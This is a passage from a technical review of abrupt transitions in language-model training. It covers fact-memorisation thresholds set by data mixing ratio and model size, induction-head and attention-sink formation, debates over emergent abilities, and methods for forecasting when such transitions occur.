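Gu and colleagues invented large sets of people and gave each one a random birth date, birth city, university, major and employer. Each time a person's biography appeared in training, its five sentences were in a new order and had new wording. The rest of the training text came from FineWeb-Edu, a large collection of web pages. To test whether the model had learned a fact, they gave it the start of a sentence, such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is", and counted only an exact match as correct.

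The models used the Pythia design and had from 14 million to 6.9 billion weights. In one set of runs, models of up to 410 million weights trained on 320,000 biographies at a fixed r. Accuracy stayed near zero up to a critical model size and then climbed quickly to above 60 per cent. The critical size was smaller when r was larger.

They then fixed the size and varied r. These are the averages over three seeds for a model with 70 million weights, for which guessing would give 0.44 per cent:

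| Mixing ratio r | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.4% |
| 0.25 | 0.8% |
| 0.3 | 7.3% |
| 0.35 | 27.5% |
| 0.4 | 40.4% |
| 0.45 | 58.1% |

The rise was more abrupt in a model with 410 million weights trained on 1.28 million biographies. Its accuracy was near zero for r up to 0.3 and reached 80 per cent at 0.4. But Gu and colleagues tested only four ratios at this size, and they couldn't repeat most of their larger runs with other seeds because of computing costs. Models with 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion weights also showed a threshold, but those runs were very short and used at most 20,000 biographies.

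### Longer training and a smoother measure

In a run of fixed length, a lower mixing ratio also means fewer views of each biography, which alone could explain the failures. Gu and colleagues therefore extended two runs at r = 0.2. The 70-million-weight model trained on 512 billion tokens, 16 times the original length, which gave it about 3,000 views of each biography. The 410-million-weight model trained for four times as long, which gave it about 200 views of each. Both stayed near zero. At r = 0.4, about 400 views had been enough for the smaller model to reach 40 per cent.

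The training needed to reach a given accuracy grew linearly with 1/r down to about r = 0.4, and much faster below that. At r = 0.25, it was more than twice the amount predicted by an exponential curve fitted to the higher ratios. As with the limit K₂* in the Markov-chain networks, researchers can't distinguish extremely slow learning from no learning by experiment.

Exact-match scoring could also make the transition look sharper than it is, so Gu and colleagues checked the validation loss, which reflects partial progress, and saw the transition there too.

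Skills can also have thresholds. Gu and colleagues mixed worked examples of calculating the slope of a line into a collection of mathematical web pages, and found similar transitions as either r or model size varied. The models had seen less than 5 per cent of the possible problems, so they could not have memorised the answers. In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026), the OLMo-2 models with 13 and 32 billion weights learned to compare entities correctly, while those with 1 and 7 billion kept using a shortcut based on position.

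### Deriving the threshold

Lack of capacity can't explain the failures. A biography contains about 46 bits of information, not counting the name, so 320,000 of them contain about 15 million bits. Gu and colleagues cite Allen-Zhu and Li, who found that language models store about two bits per weight. At that rate, the biographies would take up about a tenth of the 70-million-weight model's capacity.

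The explanation is that web text makes better use of the same room. Gu and colleagues consider an ideal learner that can store M bits in total and divides them so as to minimise its loss. If M₁ bits go to the facts and M₂ to web text, the loss is

L = (1 − r)(C + A·M₂^(−α)) + r·p·(H − M₁)

Here H is the total information in the facts, and p is how often each fact appears within its own source. C, A and α describe how the loss on web text falls as capacity grows.

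Storing one more bit about a fact saves one bit of loss each time the fact comes up. The gain is therefore the fact's overall frequency, f = r·p, and it is the same for every bit until all the facts are stored. One more bit for web text lowers the loss by (1 − r)αA·M₂^(−(α+1)). That gain is large at first and shrinks as capacity grows, because the most useful patterns come first. An ideal learner gives everything to web text until the two gains are equal, so it stores facts only if

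f > (1 − r)αA·M^(−(α+1))

When r is small, the threshold frequency is proportional to M^(−(α+1)). The formula doesn't include the length of training, which fits the failure of the extended runs. Without web text, nothing competes with the facts, and the amount stored grows in proportion to M from the start.

Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, tested the case without web text by training transformers only on random 100-bit strings. Each string's frequency was inversely proportional to its rank. The models memorised the strings roughly in order of frequency, and the number stored grew in proportion to the number of weights. In this data, doubling the number of weights therefore halves the frequency of the rarest string a model stores.

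Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts*, derive a related trade-off, in which general rules and isolated facts draw on the same limited information budget. They also show that when true facts are rare among plausible claims, a model that recognises every true fact must accept some false claims too. If the model retains R nats of information per fact (one nat is about 1.44 bits), it accepts at least a fraction e^(−R) of the false claims, which is about 5 per cent for R = 3.

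### How abrupt should the change be?

With the power law above, the calculated best allocation changes continuously with capacity, although Gu and colleagues say that it can change discontinuously. Once capacity passes the threshold, each extra bit goes to the facts until they are all stored. The amount stored has a kink at each end of this range but no jump. A jump would require the loss on web text to fall in a straight line over some range of capacity.

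The change can still be steep, because the facts take up little of the model's capacity. At two bits per weight, if the 70-million-weight model starts to store biographies at r = 0.25, the formula predicts that it will store all of them by about r = 0.28. The measured rise was much more gradual, and accuracy was still only 58 per cent at r = 0.45. Incomplete training probably explains part of the difference, since these runs were short and a higher ratio also showed the model each biography more times.

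### How the threshold falls with size

To measure the exponent, Gu and colleagues made some biographies more common than others and mixed them in at r = 0.01. For each model size, they defined the threshold as the frequency at which accuracy first fell below 80 per cent. They also fitted the loss on web text and found α ≈ 0.283, so the theory predicts an exponent of 1.283. They measured 1.152.

| Increase in model size | Predicted fall in threshold frequency | Fall by the measured exponent |
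|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2.4 times | 2.2 times |
| 10 times | 19 times | 14 times |

The agreement is good for such a simple theory, and the difference from 1 is also in the right direction. A larger model has more room for facts, and the web text competing for that room is worth less per bit.

One study tested real models on PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions about facts from Wikidata. The training data of most models is secret, so the study used monthly views of related Wikipedia pages to estimate how often each fact appeared in it. In the Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families, the popularity above which a model answered 60 per cent of questions correctly fell roughly as a power of model size, with an exponent that differed between families. A similar fit gave a 95 per cent interval of 80 billion to 3.3 trillion weights for the size of GPT-4.

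This test supports the relation between size and frequency, but it provides little evidence about how sharp the transition is, because the point where a smoothly rising curve crosses 60 per cent can also follow a power law.

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) did find a smooth curve in *Predictable Confabulations*. They asked 38 models for scholarly references on 24 topics and checked about 8,900 of the references. The quality of the references rose gradually with the logarithms of model size and of the number of papers on the topic. By their formula, a model would have to be roughly a thousand times larger to raise the quality on a topic from 10 to 90 per cent.

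A sharp threshold for each fact could still produce this curve. A topic contains facts of many frequencies, and the average rises smoothly if they cross their thresholds one by one. Gu and colleagues expect such blurring in mixed datasets. The models of Smith and colleagues often named a real paper but got some of its details wrong. We would expect this if each detail had its own threshold, but also if recall declined gradually as facts became rarer. Only experiments that control the frequency of single facts can distinguish these explanations.

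### Learning more from less data

The theory has a strange practical consequence. If a model is below the threshold, deleting some of the biographies while keeping r fixed should help, because each remaining one comes up more often. Gu and colleagues tried this on the 410-million-weight model at r = 0.2:

| Share of the 1.28 million biographies kept | Accuracy over the whole set |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.4% |
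| 62.5% | 1.2% |
| 56.25% | 39.8% |
| 50% | 37.5% |
| 25% | 23.5% |

Reducing the share of biographies kept from 62.5 to 56.25 per cent made each remaining biography only 11 per cent more common, yet accuracy rose from 1 to 40 per cent. This is the paper's best evidence for a steep boundary, since r and the length of training stayed the same. Deleting more biographies lowered accuracy again, because the model can't learn about people whose biographies were deleted.

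Random deletion also worked on real Wikipedia biographies. With r at 0.1, keeping half of them quadrupled the number of facts the model learned. Adding compact versions, which list only a name, birth date and occupation, worked better. They raise the frequency of each fact without using many tokens. With r still at 0.1, adding compact versions equal to 30 per cent of the original biography text led the model to learn 20 times as many facts.

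*Cram Less to Fit More* (Ye, Feldman and Talwar, 2026) also improved memorisation by pruning the training data. In a conference abstract on the work, Talwar explains that accuracy falls short of the capacity limit whenever the facts contain more information than the model can hold, and that uneven frequencies make this worse. The remedy is to keep fewer facts and make their frequencies more equal. The biographies used by Gu and colleagues would have fitted in the model, so the two studies support pruning for somewhat different reasons.

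### Limited capacity or forgetting?

Unlike an ideal learner, a real model can forget a fact worth storing before the fact appears again. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, tested this directly by training OLMo models with 4 million to 4 billion weights on ordinary text, with two artificial tasks inserted at controlled frequencies. Only the larger models learned the rare tasks, as the capacity argument predicts.

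They then kept the overall frequency the same but delivered the examples in bursts, from one example in every batch to 100 examples in every hundredth batch. Longer gaps led to a higher loss on the task. The best allocation of capacity depends only on the overall frequency, so it can't explain this effect. In a simplified model, narrow networks learned some of the rare task during each burst and lost it again as training on common tasks resumed. Wider networks retained enough for later bursts to add to it. Updates for ordinary text also interfered less with the task in the larger OLMo models.

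Dong (2026), in *The Kinetics of Training*, goes further and attributes the mixing threshold itself to rates, arguing that a circuit forms only if training on the relevant examples strengthens it faster than training on the rest of the data weakens it. Dong mixed passages of repeated tokens into the training data of small Pythia models. The circuit never formed when these passages made up 20 per cent of each batch, even with batches eight times larger, but always formed at 35 per cent or more.

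Those experiments were on attention circuits, and nobody has run the same test on facts. They also don't rule out the capacity argument, because it too predicts a threshold that extra training can't overcome. Dong's account has the advantage of including time. The theory of Gu and colleagues describes only a fully trained ideal learner, so it can't predict how training time grows near the boundary. The evidence from Huang and colleagues suggests that both capacity and forgetting matter.

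### Why small trial runs can mislead

Developers often choose a data mixture for a large model by training small proxy models on many candidate mixtures and picking the mixture that gives the best results. This fails for any fact that appears less often than the proxy's threshold. The 70-million-weight model scored no better than guessing at r = 0.1, 0.15 and 0.2, so its accuracy can't be used to choose among these ratios or to predict what a larger model would learn from them.

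By the measured exponent, a proxy 100 times smaller than the final model has a threshold frequency about 200 times higher. The final model can learn facts with frequencies between the two thresholds, but the proxy would make them look worthless. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) cites the work of Gu and colleagues as a rare proof that the best ratio of factual to web data can shift with scale. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) reports that as models get larger, the best share of knowledge data grows and the best shares of mathematics and code shrink.

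Proxies work better for predicting average performance. In *Olmix* (2026), models with 30 million weights ranked mixtures much as models with a billion weights did, with a rank correlation of about 0.9, but models with 1 million weights were unreliable. *Olmix* ranked the mixtures by average loss over many kinds of text, and any one rare fact contributes almost nothing to that average. Researchers can therefore use a proxy to choose a good overall mixture and still not know whether the large model will learn a particular rare fact.

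## Have such transitions been seen in language-model training?

Researchers have seen abrupt changes within training runs many times. The best-known example is the formation of induction heads, which let a model continue a sequence it has already seen in the text. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) followed 34 transformers through training and saw several measurements change together between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. For their large models, this was 1 to 2 per cent of the way through training.

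### What changes when induction heads form

Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by comparing the loss on the 500th token of a text with the loss on the 50th. Before the window, the later token's loss was less than 0.15 nats lower. Afterwards it was about 0.4 nats lower, so the model gave the correct token roughly 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th. The difference stayed at that level for the rest of training in both small and large models.

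They also gave the models repeated sequences of random tokens, and scored each attention head by how much it attended to the token that had followed the current token's earlier occurrence. Some heads' scores rose steeply in the same window. The training loss curve also had a small bump there, its only one, where the loss fell faster.

After the change, the models got worse at some predictions. In the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter book, for example, "Mrs Dursley" appears twice before "Mrs Potter". The models gave "Potter" a lower probability than they had before the change, as one would expect if they had begun to copy earlier text.

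Two things that happen at once may share a cause, and for the large models there were only about 15 checkpoints to compare. The interventions are more convincing. An induction head normally needs help from another head in an earlier layer, and one-layer models never gained much in-context learning. When Olsson and colleagues changed the attention mechanism so that a single head could also match on the preceding token, one-layer models gained it and deeper models gained it earlier. Removing the induction heads from small attention-only models took away almost all their in-context learning. There were no such removals for the largest models. (Later work fits a formula to when the heads form, which the next section covers.)

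### One event or two?

Many attention heads in a trained language model put a large share of their attention on the first token, whatever it is. These heads are called attention sinks. The usual explanation is that a head's attention must add up to 1, so a head with nothing useful to copy has to put its attention somewhere harmless.

Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, looked for sinks and induction heads at up to ten checkpoints in each of three open models with about a billion active weights. Pythia 1B trained on a text collection called the Pile. OLMo 1B and OLMoE, a mixture of experts, trained on a newer collection called DCLM. The table gives the first checkpoint at which each model passed a milestone, in billions of training tokens:

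| Milestone | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least three strong induction heads | 6 | 23 | 20 |
| 10% of heads are sinks | 6 | 264 | 41 |
| 50% of heads are sinks | 300 | 264 | 419 |

Xu concludes from the first and last rows that, in the two DCLM models, the induction circuit forms by 20 to 25 billion tokens and the sinks form after 10 to 20 times as many, so the two are separate transitions. This looks secure for OLMo, which had hardly any sinks at 52 billion tokens. For OLMoE, the gap is twentyfold if the milestone is half the heads becoming sinks, but twofold if it is a tenth. OLMoE's induction heads may also have formed earlier than 20 billion tokens, since that is its first public checkpoint. In Pythia, both the induction circuit and the sinks had started to form by the same checkpoint.

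I don't think the data support Xu's contrast between a sharp transition in OLMo and a gradual one in OLMoE. OLMo's share of sinks rose from 7 to 70 per cent between neighbouring checkpoints 147 billion tokens apart, an average of 0.43 percentage points per billion tokens. OLMoE's share rose by 0.46 points per billion between 20 and 104 billion tokens. OLMo's rise is steeper only on a logarithmic axis.

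The heads that do the copying also changed after the circuit had formed. The early and final sets of induction heads shared only about a third of their combined members. In OLMoE, the two strongest early heads lost the induction pattern almost completely. Some former induction heads became attention sinks, and removing them no longer reduced the model's accuracy. Others began detecting repeated tokens, an earlier step in the same mechanism, and removing one of those still reduced accuracy. An order parameter that tracks particular heads could therefore falsely indicate that the model has lost the ability when it has only moved to other heads. Each model was trained only once, so which heads changed, and when, may depend on the random seed.

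### Structure before grammar in BERT

BERT is an older kind of language model that learns to fill in hidden words. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, trained it with three random seeds and found a steep drop in the loss between about step 20,000 and step 30,000. As the drop began, individual attention heads started to focus on grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object. Later in the drop, the model became much better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

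To test whether the attention pattern mattered, they added a penalty for attending to grammatically related words. With the penalty, neither change appeared, and the model never learned the harder grammar. But related words carry information about much besides grammar, so the penalty may have hurt the model in other ways. Rewarding the pattern throughout training helped at first but led to a worse model later. Applying the penalty for only the first 3,000 steps gave a better model, but the advantage was no longer significant after longer training.

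A second way of predicting words may explain these results. With the penalty in place, the loss had an earlier drop at around 6,000 steps, which Chen and colleagues attribute to this competing strategy. Competition between two circuits also determined the outcome in Gibson and colleagues' Markov-chain networks.

### The same ability at different times

Those studies used few seeds. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, used Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with ten seeds each. They tested simple tasks, such as continuing a numbered list or supplying the missing last token in the second copy of a string. They counted an ability as present once the model gave the right token the highest probability.

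The probability of the right token was very low for most of training before that point, then jumped between one checkpoint and the next. The jump came at different times for different seeds, and earlier on average in larger models. In the string-copying task, it never came in some of the smaller models, while all ten models succeeded at both 160 million and 410 million weights.

"Sudden" here means within 1,000 training steps, or about 2 billion tokens, which is the gap between most Pythia checkpoints. Each test used a single example. Baherwani and colleagues found that the jump comes at different times for different examples of the same task, so an average over many examples would rise more gradually. They suggest that a model may suddenly learn how to copy but gradually learn when to do so.

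### Copying attention from a later checkpoint

An attention head computes how much to attend to each earlier token and copies information from those tokens. Baherwani and colleagues separated these two functions with a patching test on the last checkpoint that failed a task and the first that passed it.

They ran the later checkpoint on the text and recorded where one head attended. Then they ran the earlier checkpoint on the same text and forced that head to attend to the same places, leaving all the earlier weights unchanged, including those that determine what the head copies. They repeated this for every head, kept the 16 whose forced attention most raised the probability of the right token, and patched all 16 at once.

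The earlier checkpoint then gave the right token about as much probability as the later one did. Patching fewer heads worked less well, so the ability depends on several heads. In the string-copying task, one of these heads attends to the preceding token and another to the token to be copied.

The test shows that the old weights could already use the information once the heads attended to the right places. But the 16 heads were chosen for their effect on the same example, which accounts for some of the success. The earlier checkpoint is also usually only 1,000 steps older, so the rest of the network may have become able to use the information only shortly before the transition.

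### Are the jumps produced by the scoring?

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei and colleagues used the term "phase transitions" for the sudden jumps in ability they saw as models got larger. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that the jumps look sudden because of all-or-nothing scoring, as in the ten-digit example from the first section. When they gave partial credit for addition, scores rose gradually with model size, Quanta Magazine reported.

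Some jumps in performance still appear under continuous scores, such as the probability of the right answer. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested checkpoints on two sets of multiple-choice exam questions. Both accuracy and the probability of the right answer stayed at chance until the pretraining loss fell below a certain value. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) lists modular arithmetic and French–English translation among the tasks that still show jumps under continuous scores.

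The jumps in correct-token probability that Baherwani and colleagues found are also evidence against the objection, but plotting probability can make a steady change look sudden. If the log odds of the correct token rose by 1 at every checkpoint, its probability would stay near zero for a long stretch and then go from 5 to 95 per cent in six checkpoints. For the probability to jump between two checkpoints, the log odds must also have risen quickly, but a plot of the loss on that token would show this more directly.

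### Two peaks across seeds

Better evidence comes from training the same model many times. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits, with 200 random seeds for each model size. At many sizes the distribution of results had two peaks, one for runs that failed and one for runs that succeeded. As models grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success once the second peak became taller than the first. Someone who trained one model per size would probably have seen a sudden jump, at a size that depended on the random seeds.

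They then replaced accuracy with the highest loss on any token in the answer, which has no cut-off. The two peaks remained.

To get a similar test on a real language model, they took Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion weights, reset its last attention layer and output layer at random, and trained it further on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture:

| Share of multiple-choice questions | Result across 80 seeds |
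|---|---|
| 5% | most near 0% accuracy, because they didn't answer in the required format |
| 10% | two groups, one near 0% and one at 25% (chance) or above |
| over 20% | all around chance or above |

With 10 per cent questions, the loss on the questions also had two peaks, while the loss on the training text had a single smooth peak. The version with 1.5 billion weights scored about chance or better in every run on that mixture. Most of these models gained only the answer format, and the experiment restarts only part of a trained network, so it gives less evidence about how knowledge or reasoning first appears.

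One would expect two peaks near a first-order transition, where two distinct solutions compete. But the peaks only show which solution training reached, and the solution that fewer runs found may still have had the lower loss.

In the addition task, the second peak appeared abruptly when the depth went from two layers to three. Zhao and colleagues take this as the minimum capacity for the task. Depth can only change by whole layers, so the experiment can't show how sharp that boundary is.

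### What the objection still explains

The results across seeds also partly support the sceptics. The chance of success changes smoothly with size, so a jump between two individual models is poor evidence for a critical size. All-or-nothing scoring still explains sharp curves when answers have many parts.

It may even explain some of the evidence from Hong and Hong, who designed their measurements to avoid it. They trained a model with 3.6 million weights to predict Shakespeare's text letter by letter, using five random seeds. Around the 230th to 250th pass through the data, the average length of the real words the model produced rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 letters, and the variety of non-words peaked and then collapsed.

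However, a word counts as real only if every letter is right. If the chance of each letter being right rises steadily, three-letter words appear later and more steeply than one-letter words. Their other statistics mostly start from the same division into words and non-words, so the agreement between these statistics is weaker evidence than it looks. They also tested only one model size, so nobody knows whether the change would sharpen in a larger model.

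In *From Approximation to Emergence*, Zhao recommends checking whether a claimed jump also appears with other scores, data subsets and prompts, and looking for a mechanism. The formation of induction heads does well by this standard because it appears in the loss, attention patterns and the effects of removing heads.

### Why the total loss stays smooth

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) suggests how models could learn in jumps and still have regular loss curves. It proposes that a model learns many separate skills, roughly in order of how often each is needed in the data. If those frequencies follow a power law, the loss from the skills not yet learned also follows one.

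Suppose that learning a skill reduces the loss in proportion to the skill's frequency, and that the frequency of the k-th most common skill is proportional to 1/k². Once a model has learned ten skills, learning the next one removes about 9 per cent of the remaining loss. After a hundred skills it removes 1 per cent, and after a thousand 0.1 per cent. Every step is still sudden, but the later ones are too small to see on a graph. Variation in timing between examples smooths the curve further.

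This explains how jumps and smooth loss can coexist, but smooth loss isn't evidence of jumps, because gradual learning would also produce it. Michaud and colleagues describe their evidence from language models as tentative. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) adds that a sudden change on one task is not enough to show whether the model has learned a single reusable computation or several partial ones together.

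### Recovering a hidden step

Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, look for the steps by following the loss on each example separately and dividing each change in it among directions in which the weights moved. They use the directions in which the loss curves most strongly at various checkpoints. Each direction's contribution is essentially the slope of the example's loss along that direction multiplied by the distance the weights moved along it, with a correction for curvature. They then group the examples whose loss changed at similar times along the same direction.

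The researchers tried this on a transformer with 9 million weights that learned to add three-digit numbers. Grouping examples by their ordinary loss curves separated the digits of the answer but did not reveal carrying, as when 7 + 5 puts a 1 in the next column. No group had more than 51 per cent carries, and a carry reaches the tens or hundreds column in nearly half of random sums anyway. With the decomposed loss, one group had 97 per cent carries, although the researchers had not specified carrying as a skill to find.

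In a 40-million-weight model trained on Wikipedia, the groups matched grammatical patterns, such as "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence. These labels are less certain because the researchers refined them by hand.

The method is better at finding related examples than at proving that the model learned them suddenly. It dates a breakthrough by the moment when a curve accelerates most, but even a smooth curve has such a moment. Movement along one direction can also cancel a jump along another, so the model's predictions don't jump. Kangaslahti and colleagues saved measurements every 20 steps in the addition experiment, which would take a lot of computing resources for a large model.

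### One path through the diagram

A series of checkpoints shows one path through a phase diagram as training time increases. The learning rate usually changes too, so its effect can be hard to separate from that of time. Olsson and colleagues checked that no scheduled change coincided with the transition they reported. Checkpoints also can't show whether a model would have found the same solution with a different data mixture, or whether a better solution existed long before the model reached it.

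Cost is the main reason there are so few paths. *Pythia* (2023) estimated that 25 seeds would cost about 10 million dollars, and trained one copy of each model instead. *PolyPythias* (2025) added 45 runs to give ten seeds at each of five sizes, which made the study by Baherwani and colleagues possible. Those runs differ in size and seed. Published models differ in more ways, but usually in several at once. Pythia and OLMo, for example, differ in data and design.

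In artificial tasks, researchers can vary one quantity at a time. Baherwani and colleagues trained transformers to compute each output bit from a fixed subset of the input bits. They varied the number of input bits and the size of the subset. With 8 input bits, the networks learned every case. With 16, they had difficulty when the subset was about half of the input. With 32, they learned almost nothing within 10,000 steps unless the subset was a single bit or the whole input.

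That boundary partly reflects the time limit. For subsets of 8 out of 16 bits, the network made almost no progress in 10,000 steps, but when the researchers nudged its attention towards the right bits, it learned the task in under 1,000. The same network could therefore represent the solution on both sides of the boundary, but training took longer to find it on one side. The closest equivalent on web text is a study by Gu and colleagues, who varied the mixing ratio and the model size but measured only what the models could recall.

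## Can a transition be predicted or flagged in advance?

Researchers found most of the transitions in language models by looking back through saved checkpoints. Developers would rather know before a run starts when an ability will appear, or at least get a warning during the run. Success at detecting past transitions is poor evidence that a method can do either, because it might detect each transition only after it has happened.

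### A formula for when induction heads form

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, looked for a formula that needs only the training settings. They trained small GPT-2 models on web text with different batch sizes B (sequences per update) and context lengths C (tokens per sequence), and added six Pythia models. They tracked the best induction score of any attention head, fitted three straight segments to its curve, and took the start of the steep segment as the moment of formation. Across 35 models, induction heads formed after about N tokens, where

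N = T × B^0.63 × C^0.38, with T = e^13.26 ≈ 574,000

With B = 16 and C = 1,024, the last two factors are about 5.7 and 13.9, so N is about 46 million tokens, or 2,800 updates. Doubling the batch size cuts the number of updates by about 23 per cent but raises the number of tokens by 55 per cent.

They trained six combinations with three seeds each, which allows a direct comparison:

| Batch size | Context length | Predicted tokens | Observed tokens |
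|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 16 million | 21 million |
| 16 | 256 | 27 million | 28 million |
| 16 | 1,024 | 46 million | 53 million |
| 16 | 2,048 | 60 million | 94 million |
| 128 | 1,024 | 170 million | 127 million |
| 512 | 1,024 | 407 million | 426 million |

Two of the six predictions are off by about a third. For Pythia, with B = 1,024 and C = 2,048, the formula puts the transition at about 0.8 billion tokens. But *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) found that Pythia's induction score was only 0.019 at 1.07 billion tokens and 0.93 at the next checkpoint, at 2.1 billion. The prediction is therefore too early by a factor of between 1.3 and 2.6, even though Pythia models were among those used to fit the formula.

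The correlation of 0.986 between predicted and observed tokens overstates the formula's accuracy, because both token counts include the number of tokens per update as a factor, and that number ranged from about 500 to 2 million. In a harder test, Aoyama and colleagues fitted the formula to 28 models and predicted the number of updates for the other seven. Over five such splits, the formula explained 77 to 93 per cent of the variation.

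Model size had no detectable effect between 50 million and 6.9 billion weights, but a modest effect could easily have gone unnoticed. Every model above 350 million weights was a Pythia model with the same batch size and context length, and Pythia has few checkpoints near the transition.

The formula can also predict a transition where none is observed. For B = 16 and C = 16, it predicts that induction heads will form after about 9 million tokens, but none had formed after a billion. At the other extreme, very long contexts may delay formation, because the head has to find the right token among more distractors.

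### What the training text must contain

Short contexts probably fail because they contain too little repetition. To test this, Aoyama and colleagues generated text from the word-pair statistics of web pages and controlled the frequency and reliability of repetition. Frequency is the share of tokens that have already occurred in the context, and reliability is how often such a token is followed by the same token as before. For example, a second "Mrs" raises the frequency, and if "Dursley" follows it both times, the reliability rises too.

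They trained 60 models on a grid of the two quantities, with contexts of 64 tokens. The fitted boundary, where the best head's score is 0.5, is

reliability = 0.156 × frequency^(−0.378)

| Frequency | Reliability needed |
|---|---|
| 1% | 89% |
| 10% | 37% |
| 90% | 16% |

The number of repeated pairs is therefore a poor predictor of whether induction heads will form. Text with 10 per cent frequency and 90 per cent reliability has as many repeated pairs as text with the two values swapped, yet only the first produced induction heads. This boundary, like the threshold frequency for facts that Gu and colleagues derived, predicts whether a model will learn something but not when.

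### An earlier circuit as a warning

The formula predicts the same transition time for every run with the same settings. To try to predict the differences between runs, Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers, differing only in their seeds, on an artificial language in which passages recur within the context. Howe counted induction as present once a model's advantage in predicting repeated text reached 2 nats, or about 7.4 times as much probability on the right token. The models reached this point between steps 5,650 and 7,400.

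The warning sign was a first-layer head that attends to the preceding token, which is the first half of an induction circuit. The alarm went off when a head's score for this pattern reached 0.10. In all 30 runs, this happened before induction appeared, with a median lead of 975 steps, or about 15 per cent of the training up to that point. The runs developed induction in nearly the same order as their alarms went off, with a rank correlation of 0.977.

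A threshold on the training loss, chosen with hindsight, had the same rank correlation but a median lead of only 50 steps. In at least one run, it triggered after the transition. A high correlation can therefore come from a rule that only detects a transition already in progress.

Howe used 15 of the runs to set a 300-step interval for the forecast, and that interval contained the event in all 15 other runs. The forecast helps, but the gain is modest in absolute terms because all 30 events fell within 1,750 steps of each other.

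Howe then finalized the rule and published it before training new networks. With a wider network and less repetition, the predicted interval contained the event in all ten runs. With a new language, it did so in nine of ten. But halving either the learning rate or the batch size more than doubled the delay, which the rule sets at 975 steps.

A proportional rule worked better. In 80 runs with various settings, the alarm came about 84 per cent of the way to the event, so

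time of event ≈ 1.19 × time of alarm

Howe set the forecast range at 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm time, and it contained all five events in another blind test at a new learning rate. After an alarm at step 5,000, for example, the event should come between steps 5,550 and 6,800. The forecast range is about four times as wide as the original interval. Nobody has explained why the fraction is 84 per cent.

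### Runs in which the ability cannot form

A warning signal that fires in every run never misses a transition, so a signal must also be tested on runs where no transition happens. Such runs are rare in ordinary training, so Howe had to create them. In some, the language contained no repetition, so the network had no induction to learn. In others, the network had only one layer, which is too few for the induction circuit.

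The alarm did not fire in any of the ten runs without repetition. This was an easy test, because attending to the preceding token had no use in that language except in induction. Howe therefore built a second language in which the preceding token helps to predict the next one even without repetition. In that language, the alarm fired in all ten runs where induction could not form, as early as step 650.

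A combined alarm fixed this by firing only if, at the same evaluation, a head attends to the preceding token and the model has begun to show a slight advantage on repeated text. In the blocked runs, the attention pattern appeared without the advantage. The advantage alone would not have been enough, because it briefly triggered a false alarm in two of ten runs that did learn induction. The combined alarm gave no false alarms in the ten blocked runs of either language, and its median lead in the second language was 1,900 steps.

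With no alarms in only ten runs, the true rate of false alarms could still be as high as about 26 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Howe reports no false alarms in 33 blocked runs overall, which lowers the limit to about 9 per cent.

Changing the training procedure can also stop a warning method from working. In Howe's experiments on grokking with handwritten digits, a forecaster that combined several signals warned of the transition a median of 10,400 steps in advance. When Howe held the size of the weights fixed, the forecaster no longer gave a warning. It had relied on weight size to avoid false alarms.

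### Random timing can still be predictable

Dong also used the preceding-token head to predict when induction would appear, this time in public models. In five Pythia models, induction appeared at about 1.241 times the training step at which this head appeared. Keeping that ratio fixed, Dong predicted the step for six other Pythia models with a median error of 5 per cent. The ratio in OLMo-1B was 1.244.

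This is weaker evidence than Howe's blind tests. Five of the six models were versions of Pythia trained on deduplicated text, and all five Pythia suites that Howe examined made the transition between the same two checkpoints. Guessing the same date for every model might therefore have worked nearly as well. Dong compared the method with predictions from randomly chosen heads, which had an error of 42.5 per cent, but a constant guess would have been a stronger baseline. The dates are also interpolated, because Pythia has no checkpoint between steps 512 and 1,000.

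Dong's result is easier to reconcile with the findings of Lavie and colleagues and Baherwani and colleagues than Dong suggests. Dong presents it as a counterexample to their work, reading both groups as saying that the timing can't be predicted. Lavie and colleagues analysed the head that copies the preceding token, which is the warning sign. That head could appear without warning and still signal that the induction head that depends on it is coming. Baherwani and colleagues found that the timing of an ability varies with the seed, but timing that can't be predicted at the start may become predictable once the first half of the circuit exists.

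### Critical slowing down

These forecasts work because researchers know the parts of an induction circuit. For an ability with an unknown circuit, they would need a more general signal, and physics offers one for continuous transitions. In the textbook formula from the first section, s(q) = (r/2)q² + (u/4)q⁴, the curvature at q = 0 is r, and it falls to zero at the transition. A small disturbance shrinks in proportion to e^(−rt), so the system takes longer to recover as r falls. Under steady random noise, its fluctuations also grow:

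| Curvature r | Recovery time | Variance, relative to r = 1 | Correlation between measurements one time unit apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.37 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 10 | 0.90 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 100 | 0.99 |

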